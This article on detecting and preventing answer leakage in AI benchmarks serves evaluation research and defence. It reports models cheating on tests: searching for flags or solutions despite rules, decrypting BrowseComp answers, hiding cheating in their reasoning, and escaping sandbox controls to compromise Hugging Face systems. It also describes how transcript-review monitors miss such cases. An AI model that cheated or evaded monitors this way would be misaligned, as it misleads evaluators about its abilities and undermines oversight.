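A private set of questions can separate leakage from honest search more directly. A model with web access can look up useful facts for both public and private questions, but copies of the test can only help it with the public ones. The quantity of interest is:

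excess gap = tool gap on public questions − tool gap on private questions

This comparison can be made with HLE, which has two private sets. Phan and colleagues built the second by reviewing thousands of late submissions, and they describe it as similar in difficulty and quality to the original questions.

Three hypothetical models illustrate what the comparison can find and miss. On the private questions, each scores 44% without tools and 52% with them, a gap of 8 points.

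| Invented model | Public, without tools | Public, with tools | Public gap | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 44% | 52% | 8 | 0 |
| Finds leaked answers | 44% | 57% | 13 | 5 |
| Also memorized answers in training | 50% | 57% | 7 | −1 |

Memorized answers narrowed the third model's public gap, so its excess gap is slightly negative even though its public score with tools is 5 points too high. Evaluators should therefore also compare the with-tools scores on the two sets. That comparison would reveal the third model's inflated score, but it would not show whether the inflation came from leakage during the test or contamination during training.

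The method needs a fairly large private set. If the public set has 2,500 questions, the private one has 500, and answers change as often as in the 8-point example above, the excess gap has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The 5 points in the table would only slightly exceed that margin.

Honest search must also help equally on both sets. If the private questions depend more on reasoning and less on facts that a model can look up, the gap will be larger on the public set even without leaks. The sets can differ in this way even if models score similarly on both without tools.

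### Questions that tools should not help with

An evaluator can also sort the questions before the test by whether a tool could legitimately help. Search should help with a factual question about an obscure bone, but it should do little for a logic puzzle about invented people, because the only useful web page is likely to be a copy of the puzzle. If search raises a model's score on the puzzles as much as on the factual questions, the model may be finding copies of the puzzles.

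New questions give an idea of how large the gap is when there are no copies to find. Anthropic ran Opus 5 four times on 49 ArXivMath problems from June 2026. The model got 90.8% right without tools and 91.3% with them, a difference of one correct answer in 196 attempts. The source papers were already online, so a leak was still possible, but there is little sign that the model benefited from one. This is a weak test, though, because tools could have raised the score by at most 9.2 points.

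Evaluators have to sort the questions by whether a tool should help before anyone sees the results, because afterwards they can easily find a reason why it should not have helped. They can also sort a question wrongly. A mathematics question may seem to need only reasoning, but the model may find a published theorem that settles it or write a program that checks every case. To reduce this problem, an evaluator could use puzzles written for the test and give the model search but not code. The run with search may still give the model more time to think, so the comparison run should have the same token limit.

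### Agreement with wrong answers

The mistakes in HLE's answer key allow a better test for leakage. When the official answer is wrong, the grader rejects the correct answer from a model that works it out, but accepts the wrong one from a model that copies it from a leaked dataset. A model that gives these wrong answers much more often with tools than without them is probably copying.

One faulty question is about speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts text and a slower one accepts or rejects each word fragment. It asks what share of the draft is accepted, on average, if the same model does both jobs. The official answer was below 1, because hardware makes tiny rounding errors. In theory the share is exactly 1, so *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the answer to 1.

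A team at Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. It found 668 sound, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions corrected only the explanation accompanying an answer, which doesn't affect scores.

Other audits disagree about how common serious errors are. FutureHouse, which builds agents for searching scientific literature, found published evidence against 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology answers, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. An update to the same post says Scale AI's own check found an error rate of 18%. An evaluator should therefore use only questions whose official answers are clearly wrong, preferably according to more than one audit.

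Models sometimes agree with a wrong answer without copying it. Zhai and colleagues tested models on both versions of the text-only questions whose wording or answer the team had changed. The models matched the official answer on 8% to 20% of the original questions and 43% to 52% of the corrected ones. The rise suggests that many of the corrections were right, though the team had also used models to find and repair faulty questions, which may have favoured answers that models tend to give.

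Some matches with the original answers don't indicate copying, because the fault was in the question's wording and the official answer was right. A model can also make the same mistake as the question writer, or guess the same wrong option in a multiple-choice question. The two models with the highest scores on the full exam, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, also matched the original answers most often. So a higher match rate than another model's is not enough to suggest copying. The useful comparison is between the same model's rates with and without tools.

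If honest searching leaves the rate of innocent agreement unchanged, the rise gives an estimate of how often the model copies:

share copied = (agreement with tools − agreement without tools) / (1 − agreement without tools)

Suppose a model matches 30 of 200 wrong official answers without tools (15%) and 81 with them (40.5%). The formula gives (0.405 − 0.15) / 0.85 = 0.30, so the model would have copied the official answer on about 30% of these questions. Honest research should lead the model away from wrong answers at least as often as toward them, so the true share could be higher.

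This estimate applies to the full exam only if the answers to faulty questions leak as often as the answers to sound ones. It also misses cases where the model finds the official answer, notices the mistake and rejects it.

A model may also copy from a corrected version of the exam, in which case it will give the right answer and appear to have worked it out. Zhai and colleagues put their revised questions on Hugging Face, and The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions.

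Wang and colleagues could not have used this test on their 149 HLE questions because those questions came from a set already screened for errors. An evaluator could use it on the full exam, but would need the model's individual answers as well as its scores.

### Cheating teachers in Chicago

Economists faced a similar problem with school tests. A class whose scores jump may have an excellent teacher, or a teacher who changed the pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) tried to detect cheating in the Chicago public schools by looking for both unexpected changes in scores and suspicious patterns in answers, such as an identical block of answers from many pupils in the same class. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year.

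The economists were able to test the method in spring 2002, when the city retested 117 classrooms under close supervision a few weeks after the original exam. According to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, 76 were under suspicion, 51 of them because they had both large gains and suspicious answers. For comparison, the economists included classrooms with large gains but normal answers, and others chosen at random.

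On a supervised retest, scores fell by more than a full school grade in the classrooms that the method had identified as likely cases of cheating, according to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*. Reading scores rose slightly in classrooms with large gains but normal answer patterns. Because both groups had large original gains, the size of the gain could not have separated them. The answer patterns did, and the retest confirmed the difference. Re-running a model's test with the leak removed can provide similar confirmation.

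In The Hechinger Report's *When test scores are too good to be true*, Jacob says that large jumps in scores are a reasonable way to find cases to investigate, though they do not prove cheating. Gaps between AI scores can serve the same purpose if the evaluator compares similar models under similar conditions.

### How far a large gap should change an estimate

By Bayes' rule, the probability of serious leakage after seeing a large gap depends on how common serious leakage was to begin with and how much more often large gaps occur with it than without it. The numbers in this example are invented.

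Imagine 1,000 models. For 200 of them, leaked answers add at least 3 points to the score, and for the other 800 they add less. Suppose 60% of the first group have a large gap, and so do 30% of the second, whose gaps come from good research or differences in the test setup. The evaluator also checks how often each model gives the official answer when that answer is wrong. Suppose this rate rises sharply with tools for 70% of the first group and 5% of the second, regardless of the size of the gap.

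| | Serious leakage | Little or no leakage | Share with serious leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Large gap | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| Sharp rise in agreement with wrong answers | 140 | 40 | 78% |
| Both signs | 84 | 12 | 88% |

A large gap raises the probability of serious leakage from 20% to 33%, so two out of three models with large gaps would not have serious leakage. A positive result on the wrong-answer test alone raises it from 20% to 78%, because that result is 14 times as common among models with serious leakage as among models without it, while a large gap is only twice as common.

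The 88% depends on the two signs being independent within each group. If the models that copy most also have the largest gaps, the second sign adds less information than the calculation assumes.

In the same example, 80 of the 640 models without a large gap still have serious leakage. That is 12.5%, compared with 20% of all models. An evaluator who investigated only the models with large gaps would miss these 80, which are 40% of the serious cases.

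## Reading transcripts and re-running questions

Evaluators can use a large gap, or a rise in agreement with wrong answers, to decide which scores to check. They then have to read the transcripts to find out what happened, and re-run the affected questions to find out whether it changed the score.

Reading transcripts takes a long time. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) audited 1,518 runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with transcripts totaling about 168,000 messages. They gave 23 medium-difficulty challenges to 22 models from seven providers. Each model worked in a sandbox with a terminal and a web search tool, and had 30 minutes or 1,000 steps per challenge.

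Every model took every challenge three times, with a different prompt each time. The first prompt had no rule against looking up answers. The standard prompt told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the flag or solution. The severe prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure, even with the correct flag.

### Four stages of review

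In the first stage of the audit, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and labelled the run as cheated or clean, citing the actions behind its verdict. Kouremetis and colleagues inspected several hundred runs by hand and found that the model did well on short transcripts but missed signs of cheating in those with more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had 111.

They therefore added a second stage, in which a program searched every transcript for fixed patterns, such as the name of a hacking competition in a search query or a command that opens a flag file. This search is as reliable on long transcripts as on short ones, but it ignores context. It reports a command that reads the flag even if the model sent that command to the system it was supposed to break into, which may be what the challenge requires.

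In the third stage, the judge re-examined actions that only the program had flagged and cleared those that were part of a legitimate attack. In the fourth, a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements and checked the judge's medium-confidence verdicts.

If the judge and the program both found nothing, the run counted as clean without further checks, so the audit may have missed some cases. Kouremetis and colleagues also didn't measure the judge's error rate on their own transcripts beforehand, and relied instead on earlier results for a similar judge.

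The judge, Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 22 models tested. Models that grade transcripts sometimes favour their own output, as Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by researchers from several evaluation organizations. Sonnet 4.6 did have the second-lowest rate of cheating attempts. But when no rule forbade cheating, the six Claude models together had the highest rate of any provider, so the judge doesn't seem to have been lenient towards Claude models in general.

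### What counted as cheating

A run counted as cheated if the model searched the web for a published solution to the challenge, or opened one. It also counted if the model looked for the flag or the evaluation's files on the machine it was working from.

Models could do general research, such as reading documentation or looking up a type of attack. If one of these searches returned a published solution, the run still counted as clean as long as the model did not open it. Sending commands to the target system and guessing the flag did not count as cheating either.

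Searching for a solution counted as a violation even if the search found nothing. A model that then solved the challenge unaided still got a "cheated pass", so the count of cheated passes is higher than the number of passes with a leaked answer.

The first prompt did not forbid searching, and the models had a search tool. "Cheating" there means going against the purpose of the test, as in CAISI's definition, rather than disobeying an instruction.

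### Giving the reviewer the intended solution

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a similar tool that CAISI built for its 2025 review of old logs. Three language models review each transcript. Each model gets a list of known cheating risks for the benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for anything new. For each suspected case, a model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, so a person can find them. CAISI's published results include only cases with an average score of at least 5.

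The reviewers also get the intended solution to the task. In a hacking challenge, the flag can be hidden in many ways, so a reviewer that doesn't know the intended route can easily mistake a legitimate solution for a shortcut. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that this happened with early versions of the tool and that the reviewers became significantly more reliable once they had walkthroughs and solution files. They had also had trouble telling whether a model had passed the task, so CAISI added that information too.

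A reviewer who has the intended solution can flag every successful run that solved the task differently. CAISI deliberately used overzealous checks like this early on, because people could discard false alarms later but might never see a case the reviewers missed. Checking for different solutions is less useful against leaked answers, because a model that copies a published walkthrough will usually follow the intended route. Another of CAISI's early checks, which flagged any internet search, is more likely to catch those cases.

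Evaluators can count a reviewer's false alarms by reading the transcripts it flagged. Dubois and colleagues recommend also reading a sample of the unflagged transcripts to estimate how many cases the reviewer missed. Suppose a reviewer flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts, and people confirm 45 of them. If they then read 100 of the other 950 and find 2 more cases, that suggests the reviewer missed about 19 cases and caught about 70%. But with only two cases in the sample, the number missed could be from 2 to about 67.

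*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at Scale AI in which a second judge challenges the first. The second judge looks for violations in passes the first called legitimate and tests the evidence for any problems the first found. A third model decides when they disagree. This process changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

Two of the Scale AI researchers also labelled 39 runs themselves. They agreed with each other on 31, and the automated verdicts matched all 31. This is weaker evidence for the automated verdicts than it seems, because the comparison left out the eight runs the researchers disagreed on, which were probably the hardest to judge.

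Asking the tested model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for an audit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) that models did not consistently admit to cheating attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases. Reviewers therefore need to read the tool calls as well as the reasoning.

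### Pass rate and solve rate on Cybench

Kouremetis and colleagues report two scores. The pass rate is the share of challenges the models passed by any means, and the solve rate is the share they passed with no sign of cheating.

| Prompt | Passes | Clean passes | Cheated passes | Pass rate | Solve rate | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 210 | 132 | 78 | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
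| Standard | 204 | 174 | 30 | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Severe | 185 | 174 | 11 | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

The standard row covers 21 models. Kouremetis and colleagues excluded Grok 4.20's run with that prompt because the model ended most challenges within a few messages without doing anything.

When the prompt included no rule, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Of the 22 models, 21 tried to cheat at least once. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, passed no challenges with that prompt.

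Kouremetis and colleagues call the 15-point difference between the pass rate and the solve rate "attributable entirely to cheating". This correctly describes how they sorted the passes, but cheating raised the score by the full 15 points only if the models would have failed all 78 challenges without it. The difference is therefore an upper limit on the leakage gain, like the leaked share in the earlier calculations.

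### How many cheated passes could have been earned

The other two prompts allow a rough test of that assumption. With the severe prompt, cheated passes fell by 67, from 78 to 11, but total passes fell by only 25, from 210 to 185, because clean passes rose by 42, from 132 to 174. Apparently, the models could have solved many of the challenges they cheated on without cheating.

Results with the standard prompt support the same conclusion. For the 21 models with valid runs, cheated passes fell from 75 to 30, while total passes went from 205 to 204.

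The individual models with the most inflated scores show this too. The table gives each model's passes out of 23, with clean passes in brackets.

| Model | No rule | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 (2) | 10 (6) | 5 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (3) | 11 (10) | 10 (10) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |

Only 2 of GPT-5.4's 10 passes without a rule were clean, so Kouremetis and colleagues describe that score as inflated fivefold. But it had 9 clean passes with the standard prompt, so 2 greatly understates what it could do. Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20 when the prompt asked it not to look up solutions, so it had evidently been looking up solutions it didn't need.

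If the severe prompt changed only the cheating, the models would have passed between 174 and 185 challenges without cheating, depending on how many of the 11 remaining cheated passes they could have earned honestly. Cheating would then have added 25 to 36 of the original 210 passes, a gain of 4.9 to 7.1 points instead of 15.4.

Most of this gain came from a few hard challenges. On five of the 23, no model had a clean pass without a rule, and total passes fell from 40 to 15 with the severe prompt. On the other 18, cheated passes fell from 38 to 5, but total passes stayed at 170.

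The effect varied even among the five hardest tasks. On three of them, passes fell from 20 without a rule to 4 with the severe prompt, and all 4 involved cheating, so the models probably did depend on outside solutions. On another, frog-waf, the models passed 6 times with either prompt, but the number of passes that involved cheating fell from 6 to 1.

Scale AI's audit also suggests that models could have legitimately solved many, but not all, of the tasks they passed improperly. Luo and colleagues found violations on 36 of 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks that Claude Fable 5 passed. The later Fable 5.1, which had only 4 confirmed violations overall, passed 24 of those 36 tasks and failed 12. It failed only 1 of the 13 tasks that Fable 5 had passed without violations. However, the two models may not have had the same access to leaks, and they differ in other ways.

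A prompt removes a leak less reliably than a block does. Eight models still had cheated passes with the severe prompt, and seven began looking for answers on their own machines, which they had not done without a rule. The severe prompt may also have discouraged legitimate work, because it forbids reading flag files directly without making clear that a model may do so on the target system. This could explain why Opus 4.8 passed 6 fewer challenges with it than with the standard prompt, even though it had no cheated passes with either. If so, the estimate of 4.9 to 7.1 points is too high, but it would be too low if the warnings made models try harder.

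Each model also took each challenge only once per prompt. When a model didn't cheat with either of two prompts, its result still differed between them 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that two runs of the same model can differ by about 4 of the 23 challenges by chance. Across all 506 runs per prompt, this variation would typically move the total by about 10 passes, so the drop of 25 is probably real, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

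### Re-running or marking wrong

Once an audit confirms a leak, the evaluator must decide how to score the question. The evaluator can count every cheated pass as a failure (as in the solve rate), drop the question from the test, or re-run it with the leak removed.

The two invented models from earlier show how much the choice can matter. Each scored 52% on 1,000 questions, but the first found leaked answers to 40 of them and the second to 120.

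| Treatment of the leaked questions | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the score alone | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Mark the answers wrong | 48.2% | 40.2% |
| Drop the questions | 50.2% | 45.7% |
| Re-run with the leak removed | 50.0% | 42.0% |

Marking answers to the leaked questions as wrong makes both models' scores too low, because each could have answered 18 of its leaked questions without help. Dropping those questions works well for the first model but makes the second model's score too high, because its leaked questions were much harder for it than the rest.

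When Anthropic revised the BrowseComp score for several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working together, it re-ran the 11 flagged questions, and 8 answers were still right. The revised score was 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have given about 85.9%. For a BrowseComp score with a single copy of the model, Anthropic marked the newly flagged answers wrong, as it did with confirmed cases on Humanity's Last Exam. Both methods give nearly the same score because so few answers were flagged.

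The choice of how to score cheating attempts matters far more when a model cheats often. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave about 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Dropping them gave 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

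METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting flaws in the test environment as well as finding answers, so the difference is not due to leakage alone. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do.

CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs when rule-breaking is rare, and having the scoring system automatically mark them as failures when it is common. This takes little work, and it stops a model from gaining points by ignoring the rules. But when those runs are marked as failures, the score measures both rule-following and capability. An evaluator who wants to measure only capability should re-run the questions.

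As with the repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks, some failures in a re-run are due to chance. In the Cybench study, if half the chance changes were from pass to fail, roughly one in four clean passes would have failed on a second try. An evaluator who re-ran only the cheated passes would blame the leak for chance failures too. Some of the three answers that Opus 4.6 lost on BrowseComp may also have been lost by chance.

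To allow for this, the evaluator can re-run the same questions several times each with the leak open and with it blocked. Suppose a model originally got 60 leaked questions right, and on re-runs it averages 54 right with the leak open and 39 with it blocked. The leak accounts for 15 correct answers. Comparing the blocked runs with the original 60 would overstate this as 21.

The evaluator also has to read the new transcripts, because a model may find the answer somewhere else. Luo and colleagues repaired one SWE-bench Pro task and confirmed that the recorded route to the answer no longer worked. In fresh attempts, one run in seven still reached the protected material by another route. After they removed that copy too, no new run reached the material, and one solved the task legitimately.

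### Why audits report different rates

Published rates of cheating on hacking tests range from 0.3% to 37%. The 0.3% comes from CAISI's old Cybench logs. *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%), and Kouremetis and colleagues compare their own results with this work. AISI's rates, as reported by The Decoder, range from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

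| Audit | What it counts | As a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes that used a published solution | All Cybench runs | 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues | Passes that used published solutions or overwrote tests | Cybench passes | 3.4% |
| AISI | Attempts to cheat, successful or not | Each model's runs on AISI's own tasks | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | Attempts to cheat, successful or not | All Cybench runs | 33.0% |
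| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | Passes with any sign of cheating | Cybench passes | 37.1% |

Differences in the denominator explain only a small part of the gap between the lowest and highest rates. The 78 cheated passes in the last row are 37.1% of all passes but 15.4% of all runs. Hamin and Edelman also use all runs as the denominator for CAISI's 0.3%, and 15.4% is still about 50 times as high.

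Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what each study counted and which models it tested. CAISI counted a pass only if the model had used a published solution to solve the challenge, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search for one. CAISI's logs also included many older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, for which it found no successful cases. Its agents reached the web through a terminal, while those in the newer study had a dedicated search tool.

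Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' prompts may have discouraged cheating. This does not explain CAISI's low figure, because CAISI says its Cybench prompt did not forbid models from looking up flags or walkthroughs.

The 3.4% found by Stein and colleagues is a share of passes, so the comparable figure is 37.1% without a rule or 5.9% with the severe prompt. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the earlier audit counted only successful cheating and required evidence that the model had obtained a published solution, so a search that found nothing would not have counted.

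AISI counted attempts, as Kouremetis and colleagues did for their 33.0%. But AISI's tasks came with explicit rules, so its results are more comparable to the 18.6% and 8.5% that Kouremetis and colleagues found with the standard and severe prompts. Three models appear in both studies.

| Model | AISI | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
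| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

These rates are broadly similar, given that a single challenge changes a model's Cybench rate by 4.3 points. AISI also used different tasks and a wider definition, which includes attacks on systems outside the test. It calls its rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

AISI's cheating rates are weak evidence of how much cheating raises scores. Its staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and AISI says its published results contain no successful cheating, to the best of its knowledge. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, but an attempt that fails or that a reviewer catches doesn't raise a published score.

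## Closing the routes to the answers

An audit catches a leaked answer only after the model has used it, so evaluators also try to block access to the answers. A safeguard can fail by leaving copies of the answers accessible, or by removing material that a person doing the same work would use.

### Blocking sites and words

A blocklist has to cover the page-fetching tool as well as the search tool, because a model may fetch a page by its address even if the page never appeared in its search results. Anthropic used a blocklist that covered both tools when it tested Claude Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam.

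A blocklist only stops copies of the answers that somebody has already found. Anthropic had to extend its list after Claude Opus 4.6 reached answers to BrowseComp questions through pages that were not on it. Most of those leaks came from public material such as research papers and blog posts, according to pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a digest of Anthropic's account. Nobody can list every blog in advance, and blocking all research papers would remove many of the best legitimate sources.

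A filter on the test's name can catch copies on unfamiliar sites, but it misses a flashcard page that reproduces a question without naming the test. Filtering on broad words such as "test" also removes pages that don't contain leaked answers. Blocking a site can remove legitimate information too, and how much depends on the subject. For example, losing Hugging Face could matter a lot for a question about machine learning.

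### Limiting search by date

A date cutoff, which Han and colleagues used as one of their search conditions, depends on the search engine having accurate records of when each page was written and whether it has changed since.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often search engines' date filters fail. They searched Google for pages from before the opening date of each of 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. They fetched about 100 pages per question, and a language model scored each page for information from after the cutoff. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions.

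About a third of the pages contained later information. At least one page strongly hinted at the outcome or revealed it for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page revealed the answer outright for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. These percentages are approximate, because people who labelled 134 of the pages agreed with the model's labels on only 76% of them.

Some of the pages had changed since they first appeared. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Other pages showed new headlines beside an old article. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal an answer, as in a timeline of US-Iran conflict that ran to 2025 and included no war.

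El Lahib and colleagues also tested how much the leaks helped. They had the model gpt-oss-120b forecast the answers to 93 yes-or-no questions using different sets of pages, then calculated its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with only the pages that leaked most. On these questions, nearly all the improvement therefore came from the leaks. But the researchers had picked questions for which some page revealed the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

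These rates don't carry over to an exam like HLE. Updating an old anatomy page does no harm unless the update includes the exam question. Copies of a test are usually new pages, so a date limit should fail mainly when the search engine has the wrong date for them or none.

The order of search results can also hint at the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) raises the possibility that search engines rank old pages by what has since turned out to be important. Letting the model open only pages saved in advance would keep out later edits, but the order can still reveal information if a live search engine ranks those pages.

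An evaluator can also have a second model read each search result and remove leaks before the tested model sees them. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), such a filter caught 320 of 341 leaks but also removed 577 harmless results, 30% of all clean results. Only 21 of the 1,377 remaining results were leaks (1.5%), but they appear to have affected 14 of the 76 questions on which the agent searched the web. Even a small share of missed leaks can affect a large share of questions because an agent reads many results for each one.

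### Cutting the internet connection

CAISI found that models in its tests used the internet most often to install software. It now runs coding tests fully offline. In cybersecurity tests, it lets models install software and visit a short list of approved sites, because it had seen them legitimately use documentation and FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers that helps with some cryptography challenges.

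A list of approved sites is safer than a blocklist. If the evaluator forgets to list a site, the model loses some legitimate help but doesn't gain a leaked answer. The approved sites still need checking, since a software repository may offer a later release of the project that already contains the repair the model is supposed to make.

Evaluators can avoid that problem with a local copy of the software the task needs, frozen at the date of the original bug. The copy should leave out every later release of the project under test. It can include manuals, because an offline model otherwise has to rely on memory. Preparing such a copy for hundreds of tasks is a lot of work, and a missing package can make a task impossible regardless of the model's ability.

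Taking a test offline also changes what it measures. CAISI points out that some tasks need full internet access, or are most realistic with it. A model that is good at finding documentation gets no credit for that skill in an offline test.

A sandbox can also fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems.

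### Cleaning the test environment

An offline model can still open whatever is on its machine. CAISI recommends removing project histories, deleting files that contain solutions and correcting configuration files that reveal the answers.

Deleting a project's whole history also removes information that a model can legitimately use. Programmers often read earlier changes to find out why code was written a certain way, and a model should be able to do the same. It is better to delete only the changes made after the task's starting point, provided that this removes the stored snapshots themselves and not just the labels that point to them.

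Before the test, the evaluator can search the whole environment for distinctive lines from the official fix. This would find a forgotten second copy of the source code, but it could miss a repaired program that exists only in compiled form, like the copy of jq in Cursor's test. The evaluator can find some of the remaining routes by reading transcripts from a few trial runs, because the models will have tried them.

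### Protecting the questions and answers

Developers can also protect the test itself. This doesn't deprive the model of legitimate help, since people doing real research don't have an answer key. It does make it harder for outside researchers to check the questions and repeat the results.

Gated access fails once somebody uploads the files elsewhere, as happened with HLE and GPQA. Encryption protects against accidental finds, because an encrypted answer is unreadable if it turns up in search results. It doesn't help once somebody prints a decrypted example in a paper, and it is weak against a capable agent if the key is public. pkm-wiki and The Decoder report that in two runs on BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

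An evaluator could set the search tool to drop any page that contains a canary string. The string hides nothing by itself, and this filter misses copies from which somebody has removed it.

Private question sets give stronger protection, but against fewer problems than one might expect. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types according to the safeguards each type gets past:

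- Direct: the question itself was in the training data.
- Derivative: the training data included the source from which somebody wrote the question.
- Temporal: the training data included the later event that settled the question.
- Distributional: the question is new, but it follows a pattern the model has seen many times.
- Acquired: the model obtains the answer during the test.

They argue that a private set stops only the first type. For example, if a hospital keeps its test questions secret but bases them on published case reports, a model may have read those reports in training. A model with a search tool may also find them during the test.

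Their claim is a little too strong for the acquired type. A search tool can't return a copy of questions that nobody has put online, so a private set prevents that kind of leak as long as it stays private. It doesn't protect against solution files left in the test environment. The set may also become less private with use, because an agent that searches for a question's wording sends that wording to the search company.

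Angulo and colleagues also point out that acquired contamination is specific to a particular run of a particular model, so a benchmark's developers can't guarantee a clean score for everyone who uses it. The researchers don't count instructions as a safeguard either, because an instruction only works if the tested model follows it.

### BrowseComp-Plus and its fixed collection

Evaluators can also replace the web with a fixed set of documents that they control, which the model still has to search. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for BrowseComp, starting from its 1,266 questions.

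The researchers first gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue in the question. It failed on 124 questions. The researchers dropped another 137 because they could not download all the pages, which left 1,005.

Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence. For each clue, they marked the passage that supported it, and decided whether the documents together were enough to answer the question. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. 830 questions passed. When annotators checked samples of each other's work, they agreed more than 80% of the time on average.

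A collection of only evidence documents would make searching too easy, so the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for these, and added the resulting pages as distractors. The finished collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer.

To check that the questions were answerable, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence for each one. It answered 93.5% correctly. People reviewed the questions it missed and confirmed that the documents supported the correct answers, so the errors came from the model's reasoning.

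The distractors came from ordinary web searches, so they could include a page about BrowseComp. But anyone can search every document in a fixed collection for copies of the test and remove them once, whereas new copies can appear on the live web at any time.

### Separating the search engine from the model

On the live web, a score depends on the model, the search engine and what is online that day. With a fixed collection of documents, an evaluator can change the model or the search engine and keep everything else the same. Chen and colleagues compared two main retrievers, programs that pick documents for a query. The basic one, BM25, looks for documents that share words with the query. The better one, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is a language model that compares meanings, so it can find a relevant page that uses different words.

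| Model | No search | Basic retriever | Better retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.18% | 55.90% | 70.12% |
| o3 | 19.52% | 49.28% | 63.49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.86% | 14.58% | 35.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.47% | 19.04% | 28.67% |
| Search-R1 (32B) | 0.48% | 3.86% | 10.36% |

GPT-5 scored 52 points more than Search-R1, an open model trained to search, when both used the basic retriever on the same documents. The difference therefore comes from the models and how they used the tool. GPT-5 made about 23 searches per question, while Search-R1 made fewer than two.

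Comparing the scores in each row shows that the better retriever added 14 points for GPT-5, 21 for GPT-4.1 and 6.5 for Search-R1. A better retriever helps most when a model searches well enough to benefit but still misses a lot, so the gain depends on the model. GPT-4.1 scored 58 points higher when given all the evidence than it did with the better retriever, so it lost far more points by failing to find or read the right documents than by failing to reason about them.

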